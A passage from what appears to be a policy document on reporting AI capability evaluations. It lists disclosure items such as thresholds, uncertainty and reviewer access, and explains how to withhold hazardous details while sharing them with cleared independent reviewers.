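6. The version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts, the range of possible scores and the uncertainty in the result.
7. The score that would have changed the decision, the date on which the developer set it, and any later change to the threshold.
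8. The role of each result in the decision, including results that pointed the other way, and the date or event that will trigger a new test.

Developers can publish nearly all of this without printing any dangerous questions. If the reason for a task would reveal a way to cause harm, they can describe the step in general terms and give the full version to independent reviewers with the right clearance. Developers should name the reviewers in the report, state what those reviewers saw, and include their conclusions even if they disagree with the developer's.
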